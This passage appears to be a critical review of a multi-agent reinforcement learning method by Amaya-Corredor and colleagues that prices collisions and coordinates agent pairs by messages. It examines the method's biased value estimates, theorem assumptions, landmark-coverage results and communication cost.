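This convenience makes the agents too cautious. The scores are estimated as if each pair will pursue reward and ignore collisions after the current action. Suppose one route leads to a choice between a reward of 10 with a score of −5 and a reward of 9 with no collision. Another route gives 7 with no collision. At a price of 1, the agents value the first route at $10-5=5$ and take the second, although they could have earned 9 by taking the first and then avoiding the collision. Learning one estimate that takes the price as an input, as in state augmentation,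 would remove this error, but Amaya-Corredor and colleagues have not tested that version.

They prove that, if each pair explores every situation often enough, both estimates converge for that pair on its own. Adding the pairs' estimates together introduces an error if any agent belongs to more than one pair. For example, if an agent can help either of two partners and each task is worth 1, the estimates add up to 2, although the agent can do only one task. Messages help the agents choose between the tasks now, but the learned values of future steps still include the error. With the tests' discount factor of 0.99, the general bound allows an error of 0.01 per step to grow into a loss of 200, twice the total for a team earning 1 per step.

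A second theorem states that the average price converges to the dual optimum and that the resulting policy is optimal. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues note that the theorem does not strictly apply to the policy the agents carry out, because that policy relies on the overcautious estimates. The theorem also assumes strong duality for product policies, based on a cited proof for a single agent. The two agents that had to match satisfy the theorem's conditions but have a duality gap of 0.414, so strong duality does not hold for them.

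In practice the messages may close that gap, because they let agents choose a joint action. If the matching problem repeats, price changes would make both agents switch between A and B together, but the agents would need messages at every decision.

The method also relies on central information. During training, each agent adjusts its own price after every episode, but a central step averages the prices. Calculating each agent's training reward requires the positions of all the agents, because the reward measures how much worse the team would do without that agent. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues suggest replacing the central average with messages between neighbours, but have not tried this.

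Teams of three to ten simulated agents had to cover as many landmarks as there were agents, without overlapping. With three agents and moderate prices, the method covered 70–82% of the landmarks, while independent learners covered 16–21% and had many more collisions. An older coordination-graph method without a price covered about 22% in one setting, so exchanging messages does not explain the whole advantage. Part of the advantage may come from the training rewards, which credit each agent with its own contribution. With ten agents, MAPPO sometimes matched the method's coverage, but its results varied more. Each result is an average of only two training runs.

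These tests provide little evidence about whether the price can enforce a limit. The training target was zero collisions, which no policy can beat, so the theorem's requirement of some slack was not met. Every collision also raised the price, and no outcome lowered it. After training, the researchers set the price by hand and recorded the results at each value. Prices of 5 or more reduced coverage and sometimes caused new collisions as agents swerved to avoid each other.

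Coordinating pairs takes far more communication than agreeing on one price. Ten agents form 45 pairs, each agent has 25 possible actions, and each decision takes ten rounds of messages. If one member of each pair does the pair's calculations, the team exchanges about 22,500 numbers per decision. By comparison, a building in the grid test sends its neighbours one number per hour.
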